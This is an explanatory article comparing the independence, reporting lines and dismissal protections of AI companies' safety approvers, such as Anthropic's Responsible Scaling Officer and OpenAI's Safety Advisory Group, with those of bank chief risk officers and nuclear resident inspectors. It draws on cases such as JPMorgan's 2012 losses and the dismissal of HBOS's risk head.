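# Independence of AI safety officers compared with bank risk officers and nuclear inspectors

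## What a safety approver does and what independence means

A safety approver is the person or committee inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company whose judgement the company requires before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. The job is new. In 2023, developers of the most capable AI systems (frontier models) began to publish safety policies that named worrying abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the precautions they would take if a model had them. The safety approver judges whether a model has any of these abilities and whether the precautions are good enough, and normally works for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it.

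Banks and nuclear plants have faced a version of this problem for longer, and they handle it differently. A large bank employs a chief risk officer (CRO) to check the people who earn the bank's money. The US government stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the plants can't hire or dismiss them.

### The roles and their powers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the task to a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, dates the post to the first version of the company's safety policy, in September 2023. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the RSO is a member of staff who carries out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and receives reports of breaches. Every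 three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which its own experts draft. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial interest in the company, are told of the decision afterwards. However, they must also approve it if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. On paper, the RSO can stop a model by withholding one of the two approvals it always needs, but neither the procedures nor the governance commitments cover what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree.

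At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads two staff reports, one on a new model's dangerous capabilities and one on the planned safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The same leadership picks the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision. The SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but it cannot stop a launch. It is therefore an adviser, though its place in OpenAI's process is roughly that of the RSO in Anthropic's. These arrangements may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model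 neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Safety approval is also spreading from release back into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Whoever approves this documentation has to judge a model that is still changing.

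A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) is a senior executive on the bank's payroll who measures the risks that traders and lenders take and enforces limits on them. The CRO can usually block a trade or loan that would break a limit, or refer it to a more senior committee. Trades and loans within the limits generally don't need the CRO's personal consent, and the chief executive and the board can raise the limits. Some banks give the CRO something closer to a veto than others do.

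A resident inspector works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. The NRC stations the inspector full time at one plant to watch the work of the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence. The inspector does not approve the plant's daily decisions and cannot personally order a reactor to shut down. An inspector with an urgent concern raises it with the plant's managers and with superiors at the NRC, which can order a shutdown.

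### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide risk work using the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might adopt it. The first line is the people who make and sell the product. They take the risks and have to manage them. The second line, which includes the risk and compliance departments, advises, monitors and challenges the first. A unit like this, which checks the business and earns no revenue, is usually called a control function. Both of these lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two and reports to the board.

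The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to focus more on the chief risk officer (CRO) and the board's risk committee. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted it.

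The CRO heads the second line, and the SAG would fit there too, since it reviews other people's work and makes recommendations. The RSO is harder to place. Interpreting the policy and checking contracts against it are second-line tasks, but the RSO also shares the final decision with the chief executive, and so belongs to the management that a second line is supposed to challenge. The choice of office-holders makes the RSO's position even less clear. In October 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, handed the RSO post to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer. Schuett gives both the chief technology officer and the chief science officer as examples of where first-line responsibility ends up, because they run product development and research.

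Resident inspectors stand outside all three lines. Schuett discusses a 2015 proposal by Arndorfer and Minto to count supervisory authorities and external auditors as a fourth line for financial institutions, and the inspector would belong there. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a comparable division for AI companies: a named owner for each risk, oversight by the board, and an audit function insulated from peer pressure. As part of its auditing, Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

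It is unclear how well the three lines model works, even in banking. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The available evidence concerns internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey was small, measured only perceptions, and is not evidence about the second line, where a safety approver would sit. The second line has also drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Arndorfer and Minto argued that its staff work too close to the profit-seekers, adopt their attitude to risk, and often lack the skill to challenge them. Zhivitskaya added that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An approver could therefore never refuse anything, even at a company whose organisation chart shows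 all three lines correctly.

### Independence, authority and expertise

A safety approver can be too close to the business, lack expertise or lack authority, and these faults have separate remedies. Independence means that the approver can reach and state an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. Expertise determines whether that conclusion is likely to be correct, and authority determines what must happen once the approver has stated it.

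Anthropic's governance commitments include more guarantees of independence for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who publish comments but cannot block anything, than for the RSO, who can block a model. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their own organisation may hold a financial interest in Anthropic. They may have no family or romantic ties to its staff, their organisation should not get all its income from Anthropic and similar companies, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. The commitments set no such conditions for the RSO.

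In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed that AI labs copy bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct, and the bank has its own income. Caputo noted that under an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, the board relied on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for the information it needed to check the chief executive, but the chief executive controlled who sat on the SAG. The current version still leaves those appointments to the chief executive or a designate.

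Formal authority can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. A halt doesn't prove that an approver has power either. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei wanted that pause, so it doesn't show whether the RSO could stop a launch he wanted.

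Expertise tends to conflict with independence. The people best equipped to judge a frontier model have often built one, and they are likely to have friends at the companies that do and to own shares in them. An outsider without those ties may not know which test result to distrust. This conflict matters more as the evidence becomes less clear-cut, because a subjective assessment needs a better expert and leaves more room for that expert's interests to influence the result. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one of its capability thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

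### What a refusal costs the approver: an illustration

A small calculation gives some idea of how the protections interact. The numbers are fictitious and describe no real officer.

Take an approver whom nothing moves except self-interest. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes serious harm if the company goes ahead, *L* the approver's own loss if harm follows, and *C* the personal cost of refusing. Approving costs the approver *p* × *L* on average and refusing costs *C*, so the approver approves whenever

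*p* × *L* < *C*

or, put differently, whenever *p* is below *C* ÷ *L*.

*C* has three parts. Suppose the job is worth $3m to the approver and refusing raises the probability of losing it by 0.2, for an expected loss of $0.6m. A $0.2m bonus also depends on the launch. The approver owns $20m of company shares, which would fall 3% on news of the delay, losing another $0.6m. *C* is therefore $1.4m. If the model does cause harm, the approver loses $10m in future career earnings and $10m in share value, so *L* is $20m. *C* divided by *L* is 7%, so this approver would let through a model with a 7% chance of serious harm.

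| Arrangement | *C* | *L* | Chance of harm tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.4m | $20m | 7% |
| Added dismissal risk cut from 0.2 to 0.05 | $0.95m | $20m | 4.75% |
| Bonus removed | $1.2m | $20m | 6% |
| Shares removed | $0.8m | $10m | 8% |
| Dismissal risk cut and bonus removed | $0.75m | $20m | 3.75% |
| Dismissal risk cut, bonus and shares removed | $0.15m | $10m | 1.5% |

In the row for shares alone, removing the shares makes the approver slightly more permissive. Shares give the approver a reason to approve, because a delay lowers their price, but also a reason to refuse, because a disaster would lower it much further. By themselves, they would lead their owner to tolerate a 6% chance of harm ($0.6m ÷ $10m), which is stricter than the starting point. Once job security has improved and the bonus has gone, the shares are the largest remaining reason to approve, and removing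 them lowers the tolerated chance from 3.75% to 1.5%. These results depend on the share price falling after the harm. If it would not fall, *L* at the starting point drops to $10m and the approver tolerates a 14% chance. Banks also act on *L* directly by paying part of a reward years later (deferral) and taking back pay already given if harm comes to light (clawback).

Even 1.5% may be far too high, because *L* counts only the approver's own losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets its legal duties, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. To avoid a personal cost of $1.4m, this approver accepts a 7% chance of $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $70m to other people.

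In some industries a regulator takes this choice away from the individual. Campos and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers there judge whether an aircraft meets a limit they did not choose. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. Anthropic has since moved further towards discretion. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place, which gave an RSO a rule to cite. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the company no longer promises to keep its own risks at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do, and it must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. Without a fixed number to apply, the approver's own threshold matters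 more.

The calculation leaves out the approver's conscience and the possibility that they misjudge the risk. Someone who took the job out of worry about AI might refuse at a 1% chance of harm and accept the loss. An approver who puts the risk at 1% when it is 10% will approve in every row of the table, however well protected they are. Budgets also matter, because staff, computing power and time determine how well anyone knows *p*.

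The sum also omits the benefits that other people lose through a delay, so as *C* approaches zero, a purely selfish approver refuses anything with the slightest risk. Anthropic gives another reason to worry about needless refusals, which is that if careful developers stop alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A sensible design would therefore not simply minimize the tolerated chance.

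The calculation's last assumption is that a refusal stops the launch. Suppose instead that leadership overrules half of all refusals, while refusing hurts the approver as much as before and the approver loses as much if harm follows. Refusing then averts only half of the expected loss, so the chance of harm the approver will tolerate at the starting point doubles from 7% to 14%. An approver with a written objection on file might avoid the career part of that loss. The reporting line matters because it determines whether a refusal gets past the executive who wanted the launch and reaches someone with the power to uphold it.

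## Reporting lines to the board

An executive who reports only to the chief executive has no one else to turn to when the two disagree. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, bank regulators addressed this by having the chief risk officer also report to the board's risk committee. Nuclear regulators had long asked plant owners for a looser arrangement. AI companies have mostly designed their own arrangements, which vary widely in how easily a safety approver's objection can reach a director.

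### The bank rules

The international model is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which replaced guidance from 2010. The committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors, and its guidance has no legal force until national authorities adopt it. Under the current text, the committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the chief risk officer (CRO) of a large bank should report directly to the full board or its risk committee, and should be free to approach either at any time. The CRO should not manage anything that earns revenue and, in principle, should not hold a second senior post such as chief financial officer (known as dual hatting). The risk committee's chair and most of its members should be independent, and the chair may not also chair the board or another committee.

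The CRO should also be able to meet these directors without executives present. A risk officer who thinks the chief executive is wrong may soften the criticism if the chief executive is there. Private sessions work best when they are on the agenda of every meeting, because a CRO who has to ask for one alerts the chief executive that something is wrong. The Basel text calls for regular contact and the ability to meet privately, but sets no frequency for private meetings.

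In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, turn much of this into law for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The risk committee can have no other job. It must meet and receive a report from the CRO at least quarterly, and keep records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The Federal Reserve requires the same dual reporting at holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

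The line to the chief executive keeps the CRO involved while the bank is still planning a product or a purchase, when an objection is easy to act on. The line to the committee matters once the CRO has lost the argument with management. A CRO who reported only to the committee might learn of a deal after the bank had signed it. But a CRO with both lines still works every day for a chief executive who can make the job unpleasant, and Regulation YY doesn't rank the two lines or specify what the CRO should do when the chief executive and the committee disagree. For the US operations of foreign banks, the regulation instead requires the US risk officer to report to the US risk committee and the bank's global CRO, so both superiors are responsible for risk.

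The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, deals with disagreement more directly in its heightened standards, a set of guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. If the risk staff and a business unit disagree significantly over a risk, the risk staff should tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. The risk staff should also tell the board or the committee if they disagree significantly with the chief executive, or if the chief executive is ignoring the bank's risk framework or letting business units ignore it. This makes it easier for a risk officer to speak up, because reporting the dispute is part of the job.

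The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 gives the head of risk direct access, where necessary, to the "management body in its supervisory function". This is the supervisory board in countries where companies have two boards, and the non-executive directors elsewhere. The head of risk can warn this body without going through senior management, though everyday reporting may still go through executives. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amends the 2013 directive and applies in stages from January 2026. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025) reported that the European Banking Authority had begun consulting on matching changes to its governance guidelines.

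American regulators are moving towards lighter rules. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, to reduce the burden on banks and focus on those that pose the greatest risk to the system. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, this would cut the number of institutions covered from about 38 to eight. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026. If the proposal takes effect, a bank with $300 billion in assets would probably still have a CRO with two superiors, because Regulation YY would still apply to its holding company. But the OCC would no longer generally expect the bank's risk staff to tell the board when they disagree with the chief executive.

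*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that on 27 August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasted such risks with concerns about process and documentation. A poor reporting line can look like a concern about process until the bank loses money, so examiners may find it harder to object to one early.

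### Who controls what directors see

Directors can only ask about problems they have some hint of. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes senior management responsible for keeping the board informed, including about broken risk limits, failed controls and matters whistleblowers raised. The board therefore depends on the people it supervises for much of its evidence.

The CRO's reports to the risk committee are the main counterweight. They cover the bank's current risks, how much of each limit it has used, any breaches and the plans for dealing with them. Risk staff should also explain the assumptions and possible weaknesses of the models behind their figures, and the board should decide whether it needs more or less information. Board minutes may record dissenting opinions and should be available to the supervisor on request.

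The Basel text also recommends that risk information be concise and prioritised, so that directors aren't overwhelmed by detail. That is sensible, but it gives power to whoever writes the summary. If an AI company's evaluators write 200 pages on a new model and the directors receive two, the person who writes those two pages decides whether the directors learn that one evaluator thought a key test was too easy. A private session helps only if someone in it has read the full report and is willing to discuss what was left out of the summary.

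### Quality assurance at nuclear plants

Nuclear licensees have their own quality assurance staff, who verify that work affecting safety, such as a weld or a pump repair, meets its specification. Unlike resident inspectors, they can be employees of the licensee. The first criterion of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, quoted in NRC slides (2009), protects them. It requires that they have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

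The criterion also entitles the person responsible for quality assurance to direct access to whatever levels of management the job requires. But it lets the licensee choose its own reporting structure and doesn't require anyone to report to the board. This flexibility suits an industry in which a small supplier and the owner of several reactors have to meet the same standard. It also lets a licensee set a low bar for what counts as sufficient. Such a loose rule can work in large part because the NRC can inspect the arrangement and disagree.

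Appendix B is more useful to AI companies than the bank rules because it also addresses schedule pressure. The bank rules mostly separate the CRO from revenue. A safety approver is likely to feel schedule pressure most in the weeks before a launch. By Appendix B's standard, the approver should not report to the executive responsible for the launch date.

### The failure at JPMorgan

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had a bank-wide chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but one unit, the Chief Investment Office, still lost at least $6.2 billion. The office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened.

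The unit's risk officers formally belonged to the bank's independent risk organisation, but in practice they answered to Ina Drew, who ran the unit. The unit had no formally titled chief risk officer until January 2012, and the person who then took the post had little background in risk management. The unit's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and its regular members all came from the unit.

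The bank's monitoring recorded more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, but the usual response was to raise the limit, tolerate the breach or question the measure. In January, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. The bank temporarily raised the limit. By the end of the month, the unit had also introduced a new value-at-risk model that one of its own staff had developed. Its reported value at risk fell by about half, and the traders kept adding to the position.

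Reporting lines were only one cause. The risk unit also lacked staff and experience, and senior managers outside it knew about some of the breaches and did not stop the trading. Still, the case shows a weakness in any rule that covers only the top of the organisation. A bank can give its CRO full access to the board and gain little if the people who send the CRO figures work, in effect, for the traders. The same could happen at an AI company if its safety approver has excellent access to directors but the evaluators who test the models report to the head of the team that trained them.

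### Approval chains at AI companies

Anthropic's RSO and chief executive make decisions jointly, and the board normally hears about them afterwards. An earlier version of the company's policy, from October 2024, allowed the RSO to propose policy changes to the board and required the RSO to notify it promptly of any breach that posed a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. That duty to notify doesn't obviously cover an RSO who thinks that a launch complies with the policy but is a mistake, or one who has lost an argument with the chief executive over how dangerous a model is. The OCC's rule on disagreements covers both cases. Anthropic could easily copy it, which would fill the gap in the present policy over what happens when the RSO and chief executive disagree.

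Two other features of the RSO's job would be unusual at a bank. Jared Kaplan was chief science officer when he became RSO, and the Basel guidance discourages that sort of dual hatting. The RSO also approves decisions, whereas the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that a CRO who sits on the committee that approves loans may later have to criticise a loan they voted for. Some banks therefore give the CRO only a veto, which still lets them stop a deal but doesn't require them to approve every deal that goes through.

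At OpenAI, an objection can in principle pass through three levels. The SAG makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit) controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, reviewed the change because they oversee charities. Each agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions.

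Under the Delaware conditions, the Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may still attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors regularly get. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

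This gives directors a stronger power to stop a launch than the bank rules do, since a bank's risk committee mostly approves policies and oversees limits. But that power belongs to the directors, and the SAG below them is in a weak position because management still picks its members. The committee may demand reports from leadership, but it has to know which ones to demand. The chair's right to see what other directors see is of little use if management has told none of them about the problem.

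The other large developers have said less about the board. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In August 2025, xAI said it intended to name an owner for each major risk, which is a first-line job in the three lines model. To reach the board, an approver in any of these systems would rely more on a good relationship with a director than on a rule.

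### The White House Accord and the EU Code

Newer commitments could make these arrangements more uniform. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and President Trump signed the White House Accord, a list of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

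A company can form a safety team and place it under the head of product, so the January standards matter more to independence than the December deadline. A useful standard could simply require the head of the team to report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive, meet privately with that committee at every regular meeting, and tell it about any serious disagreement with the chief executive before the launch. Because the Accord is voluntary, an approver who cited such a standard would still be in a weaker position than a CRO who can cite a federal regulation.

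The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment closely follows the three lines model. The heads of research or product, for instance, are responsible for the risks their work creates. A senior executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. Someone else, such as a chief audit executive, provides assurance, meaning evidence that the whole system works. A committee of the board, or an equivalent body, oversees them all.

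Under the Code, the executive who monitors risks must not also be directly responsible for the core activities that create them, such as research and product development. A chief science officer would have trouble meeting that condition. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, could assign the role to someone other than its RSO, but it would then have two senior people judging risk and would need to explain how their responsibilities relate. OpenAI and Google have also signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment.

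Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code requires companies to report the results of these assessments to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the work and how. A company could comply with a strong audit department or a much weaker arrangement.

### Can a board that depends on management protect anyone?

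Sceptics can reasonably doubt that a reporting line to the board is worth much. Directors are part-time, often know less about the technology than the staff do, and get most of their information from executives. By the time an approver appeals to them, the chief executive may already have told them that the concern is overblown.

OpenAI's history offers some support for this. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly tell how well those processes were working. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the dismissal. But the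 board could have dismissed Altman for other reasons and still have been badly informed about safety.

JPMorgan's board had the same problem, despite much heavier regulation. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had learned of serious weaknesses in how the bank's Chief Investment Office valued its trades but had not promptly told the board's audit committee. The bank admitted the facts and paid the commission $200 million.

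The usual response is to give directors a source of information independent of the people who make or approve the decisions. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposes using the third line, internal audit, which usually reports to the board's audit committee rather than to senior management. Internal auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a point of contact for whistleblowers. Schuett means a permanent department that examines how the company manages risk, including the quality of its model tests, whereas AI researchers often use "internal audit" for any test a company runs on its own model.

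Bank rules give internal audit its own route to the board. Under the OCC standards, the chief audit executive has unrestricted access to the audit committee, which also approves the audit plan. The auditors should tell that committee if business units or risk staff are not following the bank's risk framework. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says auditors should also have access to any record, including the minutes of every decision-making body, and that their reports should reach the board without interference from management. A director who sits on both the risk and audit committees can compare what the CRO says with what the auditors found.

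At an AI company, an auditor could choose a recent launch and compare the evaluators' original report and the safety approver's recommendation with the papers sent to the board. If the evaluators had recorded a doubt that the board papers left out, the auditor would report the omission. This work requires patience and access to documents, but the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model was dangerous, so it would partly make up for the shortage of independent experts.

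Gomez and colleagues place this sort of check at the governance level, which covers matters such as release decisions, escalation and powers to override. They compare it with audits of the model itself and of the systems around it:

| What auditors examine | Examples | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
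| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release decisions, escalation to the board, powers to override | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings are the paper's own judgements and are not based on results from any frontier developer. But they suggest that a company could begin with the check that does most for the approver's independence and costs least. This check would not replace examining the models, because the evaluators' answer can be wrong even if everyone reports it honestly to the board.

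Timing is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A company that ran one audit a year would therefore release about three models between audits, and the directors might not learn that someone had suppressed a warning until long after the model was in use. JPMorgan's auditors criticised the Chief Investment Office's controls in a report at the end of March 2012, but by then the position had grown to its full size. More frequent audits, or a quick review before an important launch, would help but would also make more work for the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions.

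Auditors also need to see sensitive material, and each additional person with access to a model's internal workings gives a thief or a foreign government another way to obtain them. Gomez and colleagues suggest granting access in tiers, limiting how long it lasts, and having auditors inspect the most sensitive material in a controlled room. They see advantages in a mixed team of an in-house chief audit executive and outside specialists. The company can then limit its most sensitive information to its own employees and still get some independent scrutiny.

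Internal auditors are still under the same pressures as everyone else. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit department, that it slows the company down, and that its value depends on whether particular people can spot bad practice. Research on other industries has found that auditors struggle to stay independent of the executives they work alongside. A second channel still makes it harder to hide a warning from the board, because an executive has to silence or mislead two groups that report to different committees. This protection is weaker if the same executive can threaten the jobs of both groups.

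## Protection from dismissal and retaliation

A safety approver who expects to be fired for refusing approval may never refuse it. Most American employees work at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Bank regulators have limited banks' freedom to dismiss chief risk officers, and nuclear regulators protect workers who report safety problems. Lawmakers have begun to protect AI workers who report safety concerns, but they have done little to protect the approver's job.

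### Rules on removing a risk officer

The mildest protection requires the chief executive to get the board's consent before removing the officer. The chief executive then has to give reasons to directors, who may already have heard the officer's side in a private session. Since 2013, the EU has barred banks from removing their head of risk without prior approval from the supervisory board or the non-executive directors. The 2024 amendments, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, extend the rule to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

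Requiring the board's consent gives little protection if the directors side with the chief executive, so some rules also involve outsiders. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position of the chief risk officer (CRO). The bank should also announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, who can ask what the CRO had been warning about. However, the supervisor gets no veto, and a bank may try to avoid the announcement by persuading the CRO to resign.

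Under for-cause protection, even the directors may remove the officer only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. An honest disagreement over risk doesn't count. Neither the EU nor the Basel rule goes this far. An EU supervisory board could approve a removal because the head of risk and the chief executive no longer get on. For-cause protection is weaker in a company than in a public agency. If a company breaks such a clause in an employment contract, American courts will usually award the officer money rather than order the company to keep an unwanted executive, so the clause makes dismissal expensive but doesn't prevent it. A company could strengthen the protection by writing it into bylaws that only independent directors can change.

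An officer with a fixed term can also expect to serve until a set date. The value of this protection depends on the term's length and what happens when it ends. A single long term avoids the problem with renewable one-year terms, which give the officer a reason every year to please whoever decides on renewal. The strongest arrangement combines a long term with for-cause protection, as the Federal Reserve does for its governors.

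At most, American bank rules require the board to consent to a chief risk executive's removal, and some don't require even that. Under the OCC's heightened standards, the board or its risk committee must approve every decision to appoint or remove this executive. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a bank that ignores these guidelines faces informal enforcement first, and a public order only if it still doesn't comply. The OCC has proposed raising the standards' threshold to $700 billion in assets, which would end this protection at most of the banks where it now applies.

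The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires a large bank holding company to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) with experience of managing risk at large, complex firms. It has no rules on who may remove the CRO, whether a removal must be announced or how long the post may stay empty. Securities law requires listed companies to announce within four business days that a chief executive or finance chief is leaving, but this applies to a CRO only if he or she is one of the senior executives whose pay the company must publish.

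### HBOS, Lehman Brothers and MF Global

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002. In *Paul Moore's memo in full* (Moore, 2009), he told a parliamentary committee that he was responsible for overseeing executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. He reported to the finance chief. The FSA had personally approved him for the compliance role, but this gave him no job security.

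Moore warned that HBOS was growing too fast and selling too aggressively. The chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him around the end of 2004. Moore later complained that his successor came from sales and had no background in risk management. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim, which HBOS settled on terms that included confidentiality, so the public heard nothing of the dispute until he spoke out in 2009. By then HBOS had needed emergency support from the Bank of England and a rescue by Lloyds TSB. Crosby, who had become deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post, as Risk.net reported in *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*.

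The accountancy firm KPMG examined the dismissal in 2005 and did not support Moore's claim, but KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, which made it a poor choice to judge whether the bank had punished a critic. Crosby later denied to a parliamentary commission that the bank had removed Moore for being "a source of challenge", according to The Herald. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a 2015 report by the FCA and PRA, the regulators that replaced the FSA, blamed the bank's failure on a combination of factors, including a board with too little experience and knowledge of banking. Such a board might well have consented to Moore's dismissal. In City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, Moore also described threatening behaviour towards risk and compliance staff, which a rule about the top risk job would not have stopped.

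In 2007 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer (CRO), Madelyn Antoncic, to a job in government relations and replaced her with its finance chief, Christopher O'Meara. Antoncic had reservations about the bank's growing exposure to property and to loans for company buyouts. The court-appointed examiner who investigated Lehman's bankruptcy found that the bank had repeatedly raised its overall risk limit, from $2.3 billion in 2006 to $4 billion by the end of 2007. Because Antoncic stayed on the payroll, a rule that mentioned only dismissal would not have covered her move, but the Basel wording, which includes "other changes to the CRO position", would have.

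Michael Roseman, the former chief risk officer of the futures broker MF Global, told a congressional subcommittee in 2012 that he had raised concerns with the chief executive, Jon Corzine, and the directors about the firm's large bets on European government debt. He worried in particular that the firm might run out of cash if lenders demanded more collateral. The directors nevertheless approved higher limits. Early in 2011 the firm replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman, who reported to the chief operating officer instead of to Corzine. MF Global filed for bankruptcy that October with about $6.3 billion in these positions. A rule requiring the board's consent to dismiss Roseman would have left the decision to the same directors who had just sided with Corzine against him.

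The three cases show how a firm can lose a critical risk officer, but they can't show how often it happens or how much difference it makes. Investigators studied these firms because they collapsed. They would not have investigated a bank that dismissed a cautious CRO and then prospered, or one that dismissed a CRO who really was bad at the job.

### The empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

A rule against removing an officer does not prevent the post from being left vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve noted that the bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of 2022. The previous CRO gave up the role in April, and the successor took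 over only at the end of December.

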